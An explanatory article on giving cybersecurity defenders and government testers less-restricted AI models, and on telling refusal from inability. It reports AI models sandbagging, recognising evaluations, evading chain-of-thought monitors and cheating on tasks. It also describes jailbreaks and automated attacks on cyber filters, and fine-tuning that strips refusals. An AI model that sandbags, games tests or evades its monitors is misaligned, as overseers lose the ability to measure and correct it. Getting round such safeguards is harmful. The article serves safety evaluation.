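# Pre-release access to less-restricted AI models for cybersecurity experts and government agencies

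## What is a less-restricted model version, and who gets one before release?

A less-restricted version of an AI model has fewer or weaker safeguards than the public version. Safeguards are whatever keeps the model from helping with harmful requests, including its training and the filters and monitoring around it. Before releasing a powerful model, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic often give selected outsiders a less-restricted version. Government institutes and private testing firms use it to measure what the model can do. Cybersecurity defenders use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them.

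Safeguards are hard to apply to security work because an honest request and a criminal one can be word for word the same. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A programmer who wants to know how serious a flaw is will often have to build an exploit, or at least a small demonstration (a "proof of concept"), and a thief would want the same code. If someone asks a model to find a flaw in a program and show that it can be exploited, the model's developer can't tell from the wording which of them is asking.

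### How a public model handles the request

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes the layers of safeguards around it. The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. OpenAI trained Astra on simulated tasks in which it has to act safely as well as answer safely, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a refusal. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, without the other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts, so about one in twelve got through, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These prompts were deliberately adversarial, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

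Separate software monitors the model's inputs and outputs. It includes activation classifiers, which track patterns in the model's internal activity while it composes an answer. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text for a second check, then either resumes or ends the answer. A fast topical classifier also scans every conversation for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and passes what it flags to a slower "safety reasoner", a model trained to sort responses by type of threat and block the high-risk ones. For users without special approval, the system also blocks vulnerability research at scale and exploits that chain several flaws together. A request about one small program might therefore get through, while an instruction to work through hundreds of them unattended probably would not.

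Filters of this kind are called cyber classifiers when they target dangerous security requests or answers. They miss some dangerous content and flag some harmless content, and Anthropic (2026) deliberately sets its own to flag some requests it knows are likely benign, as a safety margin. A flagged request isn't always refused. When the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 fire, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request. This greatly lowers Fable 5's measured skill. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8.

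In the outermost layer of safeguards, OpenAI reviews accounts rather than single messages, because a patient attacker can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions or accounts. It reviews accounts whose activity passes certain risk thresholds, automatically and sometimes manually. It may then monitor the account more closely, switch it to a setting in which the model refuses a wider range of security work, invite the user to apply for approved access, or ban the user. OpenAI concedes that account enforcement is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and will affect some defenders too. A separate monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for anything the user never asked it to do, and can halt the work.

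### What changes in a less-restricted version

A developer can loosen these layers one at a time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists helpful-only models, disabled classifiers and training checkpoints as separate kinds of access. The same request gets different results under each.

A helpful-only model follows instructions without refusing harmful ones. Developers usually have to make one on purpose, because they often teach refusal together with other skills, so training doesn't produce a finished model without refusals along the way. The model would attempt an exploit without objection, but it would also attempt a question about growing a pathogen, so it suits a laboratory better than a security team's daily work. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use one to carry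 out a cyberattack. Helpful-only models are useful for tasks that the ordinary model refuses. In tests of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the fully trained model refused to run a harmful online influence campaign, so Anthropic gave the task to the helpful-only version, which fell well short of the skill needed to run one on its own. If the classifiers around a helpful-only model stay on, they can still block its answers.

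Switching off the classifiers doesn't change the model or its refusal training. Whether it helps with our request depends on which layer was blocking it, and OpenAI has published figures that give a rough idea of how much each layer blocks. Its Daybreak programme for security defenders has a tier called Daybreak Blue. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) says this tier removes the system-level guardrails on security requests, though account monitoring continues. When asked for proof-of-concept exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of the tasks in its public form and 90% with Daybreak Blue. The figures for Astra were 2.4% and 92%, so the classifiers had been doing nearly all of the blocking in both models.

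On a harder set of requests, which included chained exploits and ways around login checks, the same change took GPT-5.6 Sol only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Here the obstacle was the model's own training. These are OpenAI's internal evaluations and they cover different tasks, so the comparison is limited evidence, but it does show that turning off the classifiers does not remove every safeguard.

A developer has to train the model further to get past that second obstacle. A cyber-permissive model is a version adjusted to refuse less security work while keeping its other safeguards. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol and offers it through a stricter tier called Daybreak Red. It completed 95.0% of the harder requests, compared with 57.3% for the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.5-Cyber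 refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without its guardrails, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

A less-restricted model is not necessarily more skilled. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat the standard GPT-5.5 on every test. GPT-5.6-Cyber received extra training in security skills, but it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because some of its reports were too short.

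OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes an example very close to our request. The user asks for an exploit and documentation for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With the public GPT-5.5, either the system flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a script that checks whether a site runs an affected version. For an approved defender, whose requests meet fewer classifier blocks, the same model writes a deliberately vulnerable test server, the exploit, and a document covering the fixes. The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 declines even for the approved defender and offers a plan for checking systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack, breaks into the test service, and retrieves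 details of its operating system.

An early checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. If the developer saved it before safety training began, it has not been trained to refuse and will try to write an exploit when asked. It may do so badly, because the training that improves its skills is also unfinished. A late checkpoint may refuse almost as much as the final product. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4. Charnock and colleagues note that the model may change so much in the weeks before launch that the version tested differs from the one the public gets.

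### Who receives these versions, and for what

Two government bodies do much of the official testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies what frontier models, the most capable of the day, can do and tries to find risks before the models reach the public. As a trusted testing partner, it can turn off a developer's cyber classifiers, which AISI's *Incident Report* describes as common practice in such evaluations. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI's agreements with developers also let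 evaluators from across government, including security agencies, take part, and they allow testing in classified environments.

Developers also contract private testers. Irregular is a security company that measures models' hacking ability, and METR is a research organisation that studies, among other things, the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own. SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Apollo Research has published its own assessment of an OpenAI model. Contracted testers do not automatically get a less-restricted version. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers by default get a model that is public or ready for release, and helpful-only models are reserved for evaluations that need them. For GPT-5, the organisations testing cybersecurity and biosafety worked with the model both with and without its safeguards.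 Some testers need the safeguards on because they are testing the safeguards themselves. For example, four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra through its full set of filters, and OpenAI told them which stage had blocked each attempt.

The remaining recipients are vetted defenders, people or organisations whose identity and defensive purpose a developer has checked before granting extra access. They include security companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Many of them had faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing, begun in April 2026, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, the scheme behind the Daybreak tiers. Its newest specialised model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, appeared on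 5 November 2026. The model's training is meant to keep it within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI first gave it to a small number of approved customers, out of concern that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026).

Testers and defenders want different things from a less-restricted model. Testers carrying out a pre-deployment evaluation, which is the testing of a model before its release, want to find the upper limit of its abilities. Much of their work is elicitation, which means getting the model to do as much as it can, and any refusal gets in the way. The developer or a government can use the findings to decide how to release the model. Defenders want working patches and a head start on attackers, and a model that refuses only harmful requests is enough for that.

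The same model can be used for both testing and defensive work. UK AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled in July 2026, and in August OpenAI was offering defenders the same model without its system-level guardrails. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports Astra's ability to write exploits with Daybreak Blue access, the configuration planned for defenders, rather than with the public default.

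### Early access is not the same as less-restricted access

Early access to a model and looser restrictions on it are separate permissions, and a developer can grant either without the other, though news coverage tends to conflate them. In June 2026, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and opened a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners. Their early access did not in itself mean fewer restrictions, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards built for that launch as the company's most robust yet. GPT-5.5, by contrast, was already public when OpenAI described in May 2026 how approved defenders could use it with fewer classifier blocks.

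Some recipients get both fewer restrictions and early access, like the customers who tried GPT-5.6-Cyber before OpenAI announced it. Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI planned to release it widely, let only a small group of alpha testers use it for advanced security work, and later extend that use to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. The testers had early access only compared with other defenders, because the public would have the restricted Astra from the start.

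### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

A common test in work with these versions is the capture-the-flag task, in which the tester hides a piece of data, the flag, inside a program or on a server where only a successful break-in will reveal it. The model solves the task by producing the flag, so a computer can mark the result. Scores for OpenAI's models on such tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*.

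A cyber range is a larger, simulated computer network, built to resemble a real organisation's systems. The tester gives an AI agent a goal within it and no further help. The goal may again be a protected piece of data, but the agent has to reach it over many steps, as an intruder would, by exploring the network, getting into one machine and using what it finds there to reach the next. A range therefore tests whether the model can sustain an attack as well as whether it knows the individual techniques. In either format, a model that declines to try scores the same zero as one that tries and fails, which is a large part of why testers ask for the safeguards to be removed.

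## Why is testing the public version not enough?

When a model scores zero on a hacking task, such as writing an exploit, someone testing the public version often can't tell whether the model is unable to do it or is refusing. The difference matters a great deal if the safeguards ever fail, because an attacker who gets past them will get the exploit from a model that was only refusing, but gain nothing from one that can't write it.

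*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways safeguards can fail. Jailbreaks have kept working on model after model. Some developers also sell a fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on examples the customer supplies, and a customer can use it to undo the safety training. A thief or a disloyal employee could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model without the developer's filters. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, because the developer has published the weights.

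Developers' own safety rules also depend on what a model could do without safeguards. Each member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework of such rules. The forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that these frameworks set capability thresholds, and that a developer adds safeguards when a model has reached a threshold and could enable serious harm without them. If a well-guarded model were tested with its safeguards on, it would appear to fall below the threshold and so seem not to need them.

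Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the two models have identical weights. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off because it considers the underlying model's ability most relevant to its risk assessment.

### Can a tester correct for refusals?

Leaving out the tasks that a model refused and scoring it on the rest works only if the refused tasks are about as hard for the model as the others. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks, and its public version refuses 50 of the 100 but solves all the others within its ability. Its score on the remaining 50 could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on which tasks it refused.

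| Solvable tasks among the 50 refused | Solved out of all 100 | Score with refusals left out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (refusals fall at random) | 30 | 30 of 50, or 60% |
| 45 | 15 | 15 of 50, or 30% |
| 20 | 40 | 40 of 50, or 80% |

If the model refuses tasks at random, it refuses half of those it could have solved and half of the others, so the correction recovers the true figure of 60%. If it mostly refuses tasks it could have solved, the correction makes it look half as capable as it is. If it mostly refuses tasks it couldn't have solved, the correction makes it look more capable than it is.

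Suppose a model can solve *S* of *N* tasks but refuses *R* of them, including *k* that it could have solved. The corrected score is (*S* − *k*)/(*N* − *R*). This equals the true rate, *S*/*N*, only when *k*/*R* = *S*/*N*, meaning the model could solve the same proportion of the refused tasks as of the whole test. The tester doesn't know *k*, so a tester who sees 30 successes, 20 failures and 50 refusals can conclude only that the model can solve between 30 and 80 of the tasks. To narrow that range, someone has to run the 50 refused tasks on a version that doesn't refuse them.

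Real refusals follow a pattern. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports the highest refusal rates on tasks that involve offensive ideas, such as analysing malware or assessing vulnerabilities, and no refusals on log analysis. A classifier could predict refusals fairly well from a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning, with an AUC of 0.827 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Predictions based on offensive keywords and claims of authorisation were little better than chance, at 0.572.

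The tasks a model refuses in a cyber test are therefore likely to include much of the exploit writing. Leaving them out of the score will understate the ability of a model that is good at exploits, and overstate the ability of one that reviews code well but can't attack anything.

Refusal rates also depend on factors unrelated to a model's ability. When Scale Labs rewrote refused prompts to remove claims of authorisation such as "I'm on the blue team", the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The harness, which is the software a tester uses to run the model, can have an even larger effect. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of one biology benchmark through one harness and 16.8% through another.

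On the hardest cyber tests, a tester who leaves out the attempts that safeguards flagged may have almost none left to score. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working exploits. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, according to Anthropic, leaving only three. The flags came after 27 turns on average (a turn is one step of the model's work), so the model had often made some progress by then, and the tester would also have to decide whether to count that progress.

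### When a refusal passes for a wrong answer

Independent testers ran into this problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 took over flagged prompts as usual. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that testers who used the programming interface got a refusal instead, and could either send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

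The benchmarking company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. It scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. A reader who saw only the second score and didn't know about the filters might conclude that 93 models are better at science. The first score doesn't measure Fable 5 alone either, since Opus 4.8 gave more than a third of the correct answers.

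The problem barely showed in the overall index, which fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% under the same change in scoring. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its own index and kept Opus 4.8's answers, so the score blended the results of two models. The effect has continued with later models. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), counting tasks that needed a fallback model as failures lowers the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 85.02% to 79.03%.

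One way to distinguish refusal from inability is to publish the refusal rate alongside the success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which measures AI agents on security work, does this for the capture-the-flag benchmark Cybench, counting refused runs as failures in the main score. A run counts as refused if it failed and either the provider's filter stopped it or the model's last message contained an apology or policy phrase and no further action. The paper calls this phrase-matching a heuristic. It would miss a model that submits weak work without openly refusing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reading a model's written reasoning can help with such cases. Even with a perfect count of refusals, the tester would know only how wide the range of uncertainty about the model's ability is.

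Refusals distort comparisons between models too. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro by far the best score for usefulness, but attributes this to the model's general tendency not to refuse offensive tasks rather than to any particular skill at recognising which tasks were acceptable. Several other models refused every challenge in one part of the test. A ranking like this is weak evidence of which model would be most dangerous without its safeguards.

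### The proposal to report both results

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI proposed in 2025 that companies test and report on every frontier model twice. The "pre-mitigation" test uses a version that refuses nothing, in practice usually a helpful-only model, to estimate what an attacker could do with unrestricted access. The "post-mitigation" test uses the model with its safeguards in place and measures how often it complies with dangerous requests. They argue that either result alone can mislead, and they set out four combinations of the two results.

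If the model has no dangerous capabilities and refuses dangerous requests, the company can probably release it in any form, including as open weights, because little harm would result if the safeguards failed.

If the model has no dangerous capabilities but does not reliably refuse harmful requests, release may still be safe. But the company has learned that its safeguards would not hold on a stronger model, and it needs to improve them before it builds one.

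If the model is dangerous but refuses reliably, the company can offer it through its own servers with restrictions. It should keep the weights private, protect them against theft, and not offer fine-tuning until its safeguards are highly reliable. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 roughly match this description in cybersecurity. If a dangerous model does not refuse reliably, the company should not release it in any form until it has stronger safeguards.

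A tester with only the public version can't tell the first combination from the third. The model refuses in both, but in one of them theft of the weights would be a disaster.

#### The evidence behind the proposal

The paper's survey of company reports found that few gave test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI's report on its o1 model did. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version but didn't say how often it still refused, and published no results with safeguards on. Google published results only for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards on. Meta described some of its cyber tests as run "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. DeepSeek and Alibaba published no detailed results of either kind. These findings date from early 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed their practices.

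Bowen and colleagues also tried the method on chemistry with four models of the time. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called WMDP-Chem, which the models hardly ever refused because the questions are fairly harmless. To measure willingness, they rewrote the questions as open-ended requests like those someone making a weapon might send, and kept the 39 that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75% on ability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three with 10% to 15%.

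If 60% on the ability test counts as too dangerous, GPT-4o needed better safeguards before any release, while o1 could be released through OpenAI's servers as long as its weights were secure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were under the limit and mostly refused, so they might have been safe even as open-weight models. If the limit is 80%, none of the four was too dangerous, and GPT-4o's weak refusals were a warning about its successors. The paper gives no argument for either limit, so the case study shows how to use ability scores and refusal rates together but doesn't settle whether any of these models was safe. The case study also relied on multiple-choice questions because the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards.

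Some people who think in terms of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting, object that a company needs only one good argument. It can show that the model is incapable of serious harm, or that it reliably refuses, and then stop testing. Bowen and colleagues reply that the other test is still useful for planning, because it shows whether the safeguards would hold on a better model or how much harm could result if they failed. I think the objection has some force when the argument is inability, since a model that can't do serious harm without safeguards doesn't need good ones yet. It has much less force when the argument is refusal, because testing can only show that a model reliably refuses under the attacks somebody has tried.

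### Before-and-after figures for cyber tasks

The cleanest comparison holds the model and the task fixed and removes only the refusals. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, did this with three sizes of an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder. They asked each model to rewrite 70 safe pieces of Python code to include SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. They then edited the models' weights to suppress refusals and repeated the prompts, running everything three times. Three automated checkers looked for the flaw, and two authors reviewed whatever the checkers flagged.

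The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, refused every request before the edit that removed its refusals, so its results alone couldn't show whether it was able to do the task. After the edit, it succeeded on 88% of the longer programs in the test and 97% of the shorter ones. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, was actually bad at the task. It had rarely refused before the edit, and its success rate changed little afterwards, from 32% to 25% on the longer programs and from 50% to 48% on the shorter ones.

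The middle model shows how the correction in the worked example performs on real data. On the longer programs, it refused 73% of requests and succeeded on 22% of the total. It answered 16 requests and succeeded on 13, so leaving out the refusals gives an estimated success rate of 81%. When the model no longer refused, its actual rate was 90%. The estimate was fairly close, but it relied on only 16 answers. The correction would have been impossible for the largest model because there were no answers to use. Carleo and colleagues conclude that removing refusals "unlocks capability that is already present" and does not create new capability. Their results cover only one kind of flaw, one programming language and one family of small models, and planting a known flaw is much easier than breaking into a system.

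Published comparisons with and without filters are harder to interpret for frontier models. Anthropic did not report cyber scores for Fable 5 because its filters consistently triggered during the cyber tests and redirected the tasks to Opus 4.8. Any score with the filters on would therefore be Opus 4.8's.

| Test, and what counts as success | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, the fallback |
|---|---|---|
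| Firefox 147: a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: average share of 16 steps towards an exploit | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: finding a flaw and gaining at least some control over what the program writes to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: reproducing a flaw from a description of it | 83.8% | 78.1% |

In the Firefox test, Anthropic gave each model crashes in 50 categories, all from an old version of the browser, and told it to build an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Each model made five attempts per category, and Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of its 250 attempts. Opus 4.8 often gained control of part of the processor's state but seldom completed the exploit.

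The gap between the columns depends heavily on the test. It is about 80 percentage points for Firefox and under 6 for CyberGym, so someone who looked only at CyberGym would think the filters made very little difference. The right-hand column may also overstate what the public product can do, because Anthropic measured the ExploitBench scores with all safeguards off for every model, while ordinary users of Opus 4.8 have some such requests blocked.

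OpenAI's completion rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber measure how often each model complies with a request. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber in exploit work as well as to refuse less, so the rates do not show how much of the gap between the two models reflects skill that GPT-5.6 Sol already had.

### Limits of a score without safeguards

Even a helpful-only model's score is a lower bound on its ability, because testers might not find the best instructions, tools or settings in the time they have. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the methods the institute uses to get more out of a model, from rewording prompts to building software around it, and says the institute has "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the ceiling that a determined actor might reach. Small changes can raise a score. In ExploitBench, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 steps when the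 benchmark's software could prompt it to keep trying after it stopped early, and 10.44 without these prompts.

Testing can also overestimate a model's ability. This happens when testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so UK AISI keeps the two sets apart. A model may also find the flag by cheating, for instance by stepping outside the limits of the task. If testers count that as a successful attack, the score is no longer a lower bound on the model's ability, so UK AISI checks transcripts by hand for cheating before it publishes results.

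Removing refusals can also raise or lower a model's ability. After Carleo and colleagues edited the middle model, its success on short programs fell from 94% to 89%, which is within the variation between runs but could be slight damage. Bowen and colleagues retrained five Llama 3 models to refuse less. Scores on the multiple-choice chemistry questions barely changed. One 70-billion-parameter model went from refusing 85% of a standard set of harmful requests to refusing 6%, while its accuracy stayed at 64%. But accuracy on the open-ended chemistry questions fell for three of the five models, rose for one and stayed the same for one. The researchers had doubts about the automatic grading of those answers, so it is hard to say whether the models had lost any ability.

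OpenAI's own comparison is mixed as well. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which also tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. On the harder ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with its external filters off did better within the standard 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Someone who tested only GPT-5.6-Cyber would have overestimated GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and underestimated it on ExploitBench. Switching off external filters avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model's weights, but any refusals the model learned in training remain.

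A score measured without safeguards can also overstate the danger of the public version. Anthropic's approved partners have a model that succeeds at 88.4% of Firefox exploits, as would anyone who stole it, but ordinary users of Fable 5 don't. The figure also doesn't measure attacks on a real browser, because the test leaves out the process sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer.

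Many cyber tests have this second limitation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses the Beam model partly on 50 capture-the-flag tasks from the testing company Irregular. It notes that these tasks are isolated from any outside network and don't require the model to attack well-defended targets or to stay hidden in a system after breaking in. The report treats a strong result as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model would help real attackers.

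*Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that a score with the filters can go out of date because Anthropic can adjust them at any time. It has already done so. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, unlike Fable 5. The article is right to object that a score without the filters describes a model the public can't use, but that score stays valid for longer because a released model's weights don't change unless the developer replaces the model.

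### Testing the safeguards as well

When critics object that testing a less-restricted model overstates the risk, the usual reply is that both versions need testing. UK AISI asks for both the helpful-only version and the version the company will release, with the ability to turn safeguards on and off, so that it can judge the risk and whether the existing protections are sufficient.

Safeguard tests need different tasks from ability tests, because testers have to rule out inability, rather than refusal, as the reason for a failure. Anthropic built its safeguard tests from offensive tasks that its older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed one, its safeguards were the likely reason. An automated attacker, built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, tried to steer each model through the tasks. It could split them into smaller pieces and go back whenever the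 filters blocked it. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks with default safeguards and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, but Fable 5 only 5%.

Counting how often the public model refuses ordinary harmful requests would not be enough, because the result depends on how hard the attacker tries. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 with single harmful requests, and the model complied with none. But specialists at UK AISI developed a new jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cybersecurity. After about two more days, they could sometimes get its help with several steps of an attack, though they could not reliably extract a complete one. Bowen and colleagues call for a separate test in which people actively try to break the safeguards, in addition to the two tests named in their paper's title.

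Testing both versions takes more time, and testers often have little time before a launch. It also requires the developer to make and store a helpful-only model, which could be a target for theft. Bowen and colleagues accept this added security risk and propose tight access controls. If full results would be dangerous to publish, they suggest that a company could say publicly only whether a model had crossed a given threshold, and send the methods and scores to a government institute.

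## How much access do testers get, and what does each kind reveal?

A developer can remove a model's refusals for an outside tester, show the tester the model's internal workings, explain how it trained and tested the model, and allow more time for testing. Developers and testers had no common way to describe these arrangements until Charnock and colleagues proposed one in January 2026. Their proposal separates access to the model, information about it, and time to test it, because a developer can give a tester a lot of one and little of another.

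### What testers can do at each depth

Some testers get no access before release and have to use the public product with its safeguards on. Request limits may also leave them with too few results for a reliable estimate, and their findings come too late to affect the release.

With black-box access, the tester sends the model prompts before release and reads the answers, but can't see or change anything inside it. The developer may include early checkpoints, a switch that turns the classifiers off, and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Charnock and colleagues also count helpful-only models, which refuse nothing, as black-box access, because their taxonomy measures depth of access by how much of the model's interior the tester can reach. A helpful-only model is as closed to inspection as the public one, so a developer can remove refusals without opening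 the model's internals, and vice versa.

Testers with black-box access can learn a lot by comparing versions of a model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Before the release, it gave SecureBio variants with full production safeguards, a variant with the biological classifiers off, and a "railfree" variant with no biological safeguards, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent can evade companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders.

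With production safeguards on, the system blocked every request. The railfree variant refused none and scored 69.8%, so the model had the ability. The variant with only the classifiers off refused just 2.1% of requests, so anyone who got past the classifiers would have met few refusals. Earlier OpenAI checkpoints tested in the same way had refused every request. This variant sometimes replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warns that this help could still apply to a harmful one. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI sent a new variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off. The production version refused everything before and after the fix, so testers with access only to that version would have missed the problem.

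Black-box testing reveals only the behaviour that the tester's prompts bring out. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the results depend heavily on which ones they choose. Charnock and colleagues note that these methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger). Rare behaviour is hard to catch even with the right prompt. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who asks 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

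Grey-box access gives the tester a limited view of the model's internals, which can greatly reduce the work such estimates take. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the dangerous answer is three tokens long, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.001, or one in 1,000. A tester who can look up these probabilities can therefore calculate the rate without thousands of attempts. Developers usually supply the probabilities as logarithms, called log-probabilities, which the tester adds instead of multiplying. The method suits short answers, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. It is less useful for exploits, because a working exploit could take so many forms that the probability of any one of them would reveal little.

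Grey-box testers may also get to change how the model selects tokens and fine-tune it on their own examples, without the developer filtering them. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts don't, so it gives a better estimate of the model's upper limit. It can also undo refusal training, so a developer that allows unfiltered fine-tuning lets testers make a less-restricted version, whether or not it intended to.

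White-box access lets testers read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Testers also get gradients, which show what small change would push the model most strongly towards a given answer, so they can search for an attack systematically instead of guessing. They can also choose the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and so train the model towards a goal as well as on examples. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. Activations may also help reveal sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

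Sandbagging is harder to rule out if a model can recognise a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's safety findings, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading software that monitors its chain of thought. Both findings make a model's written reasoning less reliable for telling whether it is refusing a task or unable to do it. They strengthen the case for also examining activations, but the evidence for such white-box methods comes from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried them on a closed model, so it is uncertain how much they would add there.

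The same three levels of access apply to the classifiers around a model. A black-box tester can only switch a classifier on or off. A grey-box tester can see how the classifier responded to each prompt and answer, and so which of the two it blocked. A white-box tester can run the classifier without the model and search for requests it misses. Deeper access also lets a dishonest tester steal more, since even log-probabilities can expose parts of a model's architecture.

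### What developers tell testers

Information about a model can keep a tester from misreading a result. For example, a model may decline dangerous questions because its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message, forbids answering them. A tester who can read the system prompt is less likely to mistake the refusal for a lack of ability.

Charnock and colleagues divide the useful information into four types: the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. They grade disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For test results, minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no statement. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. From this, METR could have learned that it hadn't missed something OpenAI knew about, but not whether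 OpenAI's tests were any good. Substantial disclosure would add the methods, the number of samples and the margins of error. Comprehensive disclosure would include full reports and transcripts, which the tester could check for mistakes.

Seeing the training data helps a tester predict what a model has learned. If much of the data is dual-use, meaning it has both harmless and harmful applications, the tester knows where to look first. In their January survey of public documents, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given testers more than a basic outline of its training data, such as the topics it had excluded.

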